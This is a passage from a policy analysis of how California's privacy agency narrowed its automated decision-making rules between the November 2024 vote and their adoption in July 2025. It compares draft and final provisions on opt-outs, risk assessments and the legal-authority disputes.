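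Cybersecurity Law Report's *Outgoing CPPA Board Member Discusses Rulemaking and Looming Privacy Issues* is an interview with de la Torre about the vote, her time on the board and AI's effect on privacy professionals. According to its introduction, she resigned after the vote, which is correct but could make the vote look like the cause. The introduction also says that she returned in September 2024 to Squire Patton Boggs and to Golden Data Law, the firm she founded. She soon wrote about the agency from outside, with Friel and Spencer Berthiaume, in *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape*, an account of the board's meeting that November.

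## What became of the provisions de la Torre questioned?

The rules that the board adopted in July 2025 are much narrower than the draft de la Torre voted against. They contain no opt-out from AI training, behavioral advertising or workplace surveillance, and they do not cover decisions that a person properly reviews. Most of these cuts came in spring 2025, more than a year after her vote.

### A 4–1 vote in November 2024

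Staff held three public sessions on the drafts in May 2024, and a full package came out in July, as planned. The board voted on 8 November to open formal rulemaking. IAPP reported the vote as 4–1, with Mactaggart opposed. The only change from the 3–2 vote in March was in de la Torre's former seat, where her successor, Liebert, voted yes.

Liebert was less keen than de la Torre on turning to the legislature, arguing that lawmakers would deliberate less carefully over complex AI questions. Mactaggart still thought the rules went beyond what the CCPA intended. Urban answered that delay was also legally risky, since the California Chamber of Commerce had already sued the agency over late regulations. Business groups complained mainly about cost. The agency itself estimated the cost at $3.5 billion, with tens of thousands of jobs lost, though staff expected the losses to be short-term.

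The CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations*, which went out for comment on 22 November, still covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, but staff had changed the spreadsheet example. The employer now runs regression analyses on its best managers' personal information to find out what they have in common, instead of using formulas to choose whom to dismiss. This is close to the example with a complex formula that de la Torre had asked for in March, though staff may have had other reasons for the change.

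### The board changes course

The agency kept the comment period open until 19 February 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires. By then Le had left the board and Brandie Nonnecke had joined. EPIC's *CCPA Open Letter* (2025), which a coalition of advocacy groups sent in April, described Le as "unceremoniously removed" in January. He had warned in March 2024 that he might not vote for the rules if their scope were narrowed, but because he left, it is not known how he would have voted.

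Eighteen state legislators asked the agency to redraft everything, according to the same letter. In *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2025), the law firm Wilson Sonsini counted 630 comments totaling 1,664 pages.

The board took these up on 4 April. According to the Daily Journal's *California Privacy Board warned of lawsuits over ADMT rules* (2025), a board member said that industry and public responses had warned the agency it would be sued for overstepping its authority. Mactaggart worried that such lawsuits could overwhelm a small staff with paperwork. De la Torre had made a similar prediction a year earlier, and the threat of lawsuits was now affecting the debate before the rules were final.

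The board told staff to delete the behavioral advertising provisions and to stop requiring risk assessments for AI models as such. MultiState's *California Agency Retreats on Bold AI Regulation Plans* quotes Worthe: "I don't believe we were intended to be regulating AI". Worthe had voted to advance the drafts in March and November 2024.

Le had said in March 2024 that formal comments might change his mind. The board changed course after a formal comment period, and the agency later cited those comments as a reason for narrowing the definition. This supports the majority's case for going ahead with the drafts. But the board also had a new member and was under heavy lobbying, so it's hard to say how much the comments influenced the change.

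### What did the governor ask for?

Governor Newsom intervened in a letter of 23 April 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *Battle Over California's Proposed AI Rules*. He warned that the rules "could create significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. He wrote that the agency could do what Proposition 24 required "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". He also backed a proposal to roll the rules back, according to Route Fifty's *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025).

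Newsom's letter came 19 days after the board changed course, so it can't have prompted the change. But he wrote that his office had been passing these concerns to agency staff "over the last year", so the office seems to have begun responding not long after de la Torre asked to hear from it, though the letter came more than thirteen months after the vote. Newsom also made the same complaint about the agency's mandate that de la Torre had made in her closing statement.

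### Adoption and start dates

Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides 'More Time to Digest' Revised ADMT Draft* (2025) reported that the board voted 5–0 on 1 May to put out a narrower text. Comments closed on 2 June and led to no further substantive changes. The board adopted the rules on 24 July, again 5–0, according to the National Law Review. De la Torre had wanted five votes for the rules, and they received them at the stage where Worthe had said unanimity mattered.

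The Office of Administrative Law approved the package on 22 September 2025. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the ADMT requirements. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to complete risk assessments for activities that were already under way when the rules took effect.

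### The final definition

The CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define ADMT as "any technology that processes personal information and uses computation" to "replace human decisionmaking ...". A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

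Under the March draft, an employer would have had ADMT duties if its recruiter treated a software score as a key factor. Now it has none, provided the recruiter understands the score, reads the rest of the application and is free to disagree with the score. An employer whose recruiter just approves the top-ranked names would still have those duties.

A simple spreadsheet counts as ADMT only if it replaces human decision-making, so de la Torre's grade book is outside the definition as long as she reviews the results and can change them. The manager who dismisses the two employees with the lowest spreadsheet scores is now covered only if no one really reviews the scores. The agency deleted the spreadsheet examples.

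In December 2023 de la Torre had suggested either tightening the definition or lightening the duties attached to it. The agency did both:

| Disputed point | Draft of March 2024 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Executes, replaces or substantially facilitates human decisions | Replaces human decisions, wholly or substantially |
| Pre-use notice | For all covered uses | For significant decisions only |
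| Exceptions to the opt-out | Different exceptions for different uses | Human appeal for any significant decision; effective, non-discriminatory tools for admissions, hiring, assigning work and pay |
| Access | Business must mention the right after some adverse decisions | Right remains for significant decisions, without that reminder |
| Behavioral advertising | Opt-out, no exceptions | No ADMT duties |
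| Profiling at work or school | Opt-out, with exceptions | Risk assessment |
| Profiling in public places | Opt-out, except for security, fraud prevention or safety | Risk assessment for inferences from presence in sensitive locations |
| Training | Opt-out, no exceptions | Risk assessment for some kinds of training |

The definition is now close to what Mactaggart had wanted. The three conditions on reviewers should stop businesses from avoiding the rules by adding a token human reviewer. But the conditions may be hard to enforce, because a business that believes its reviewer qualifies doesn't have to send a notice. A rejected applicant might therefore never learn that the business used software, or know to ask about it.

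The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions. The phrase "independent contracting opportunities", which de la Torre had found unclear, remains, but the rules now define it with a closed list that includes hiring, pay, promotion and termination.

### Notices, opt-outs and access

Fewer uses now require a pre-use notice, so people should receive fewer of them. This partly addresses de la Torre's worry that people would start to ignore the notices. However, a business may now put the ADMT notice inside the general notice it gives when collecting personal information. Customers would have one less document to read, but they could more easily miss the part about ADMT. After public comments, the agency also added a requirement that businesses explain how they will make decisions about people who opt out.

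By de la Torre's count, the draft rules provided an opt-out in six situations, and the human-appeal exception covered only two of them. The agency has since dropped the other four, so the exception now covers every remaining situation. A business can avoid offering any opt-out by offering appeals instead.

The exception for tested tools also became easier to use. An employer no longer has to show that it needs the hiring software or has tested it, as long as the software works for the employer's purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* says the change was meant to simplify implementation. Businesses therefore still interpret broad exceptions to the opt-out for themselves, which de la Torre criticized in December 2023, although the opt-out now covers far fewer uses.

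When someone exercises their right of access, a business must still explain the technology's logic and how it used the output, but it can withhold trade secrets. The business no longer has to tell people about their right of access after an adverse decision such as a loan denial, so anyone who wants an explanation will have to remember the earlier notice.

### Surveillance, advertising and training

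De la Torre had supported a right to refuse intrusive profiling at work and school, but the final rules don't include one. They contain an example much like the one Shaikh gave her, in which a business records job interviews and lets emotion-recognition software decide whom to hire. This business must conduct a risk assessment and follow the ADMT rules. If a recruiter properly reviews the software's output, applicants have no right to opt out. The business would probably still need a risk assessment, since the rules require one for inferring traits such as reliability from systematic observation of applicants, employees or students.

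De la Torre might have welcomed part of this change, since she preferred risk assessments to individual rights. But the assessment requirements also became lighter. Businesses no longer have to file a short version of each assessment, so the agency won't routinely see the list of safeguards that Le had asked for and de la Torre had called reasonable. Instead, they file counts and a sworn statement, and must hand over the full reports within 30 days if the agency or the Attorney General asks.

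The agency replaced the general provision on public places with a list of sensitive locations that includes clinics, food pantries, union offices and places of worship. A business that infers things about people from their presence at these locations must do a risk assessment, with an exception for deliveries and transport.

Under the final text, advertising to a consumer is not a significant decision, so a shop has no ADMT duties when it targets ads to its own customers based on what they bought there. The CCPA's older right to refuse the sale or sharing of personal information still applies to advertising that tracks people across companies.

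The rules also don't give people a right to keep their information out of AI training. De la Torre had opposed that right by distinguishing "thinking" from "acting" with data. A business still needs a risk assessment if it intends to use personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train facial or emotion recognition. This requirement now depends on what the business plans to do with the technology or let others do with it, rather than on what the technology can do. The agency removed the language on generative models, so the provision doesn't address Le's concern about chatbots leaking their training data.

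De la Torre's complaint about section 7002 led to nothing, and the final text still weighs harm and safeguards only in the proportionality test.

### Had the drafts gone too far?

Business groups argued that the draft rules exceeded the agency's authority. The California Chamber of Commerce's most specific argument, in *California Privacy Protection Agency*, was about advertising. It argued that voters gave consumers a right to opt out of advertising based on their activity across different businesses, but no right to opt out of a business's own advertising. This is a serious argument, since a general advertising opt-out would make the limit in the voters' text rather pointless. But the authority delegated to the agency expressly includes profiling, which the CCPA defines to cover predicting a person's interests and behavior. Either way, the argument doesn't help an employer who objects to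 the rules on hiring.

Consumer and civil liberties groups thought the agency had given up powers it held. Jake Snow of the ACLU of Northern California told KQED that the agency had "a really broad authority" to make rules. The coalition letter called the legislators' demand for a redraft "a fundamental misunderstanding of the agency's legal authority". Consumer Reports and Consumer Watchdog also argued that the statute gave the agency broad authority and that the cuts left Californians unprotected. In a later letter on EPIC's site, a coalition complained that each draft had conceded more to business and that the latest did the most damage.

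The agency said it made the cuts to simplify implementation "at this time" and to bring the rules closer to other jurisdictions' laws. It did not present them as a correction of its legal position. It also wrote that it "may revisit" the definition of ADMT, which would be unlikely if it thought it lacked the power to adopt a broader one. But an agency expecting a lawsuit has good reason not to admit to overreach, so the explanation is only weak evidence about the law.

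The cuts don't show that de la Torre was right about the delegation, because the agency withdrew the broad provisions before they became rules a court could strike down. The Office of Administrative Law checks whether an agency has authority for its rules, but it approved only the final text, and a court could still disagree with that approval.

The cuts also failed to win over the main business opponent. On the day the rules were adopted, CalChamber (2025) said they were "primed to cause significant harm" to the state's economy.
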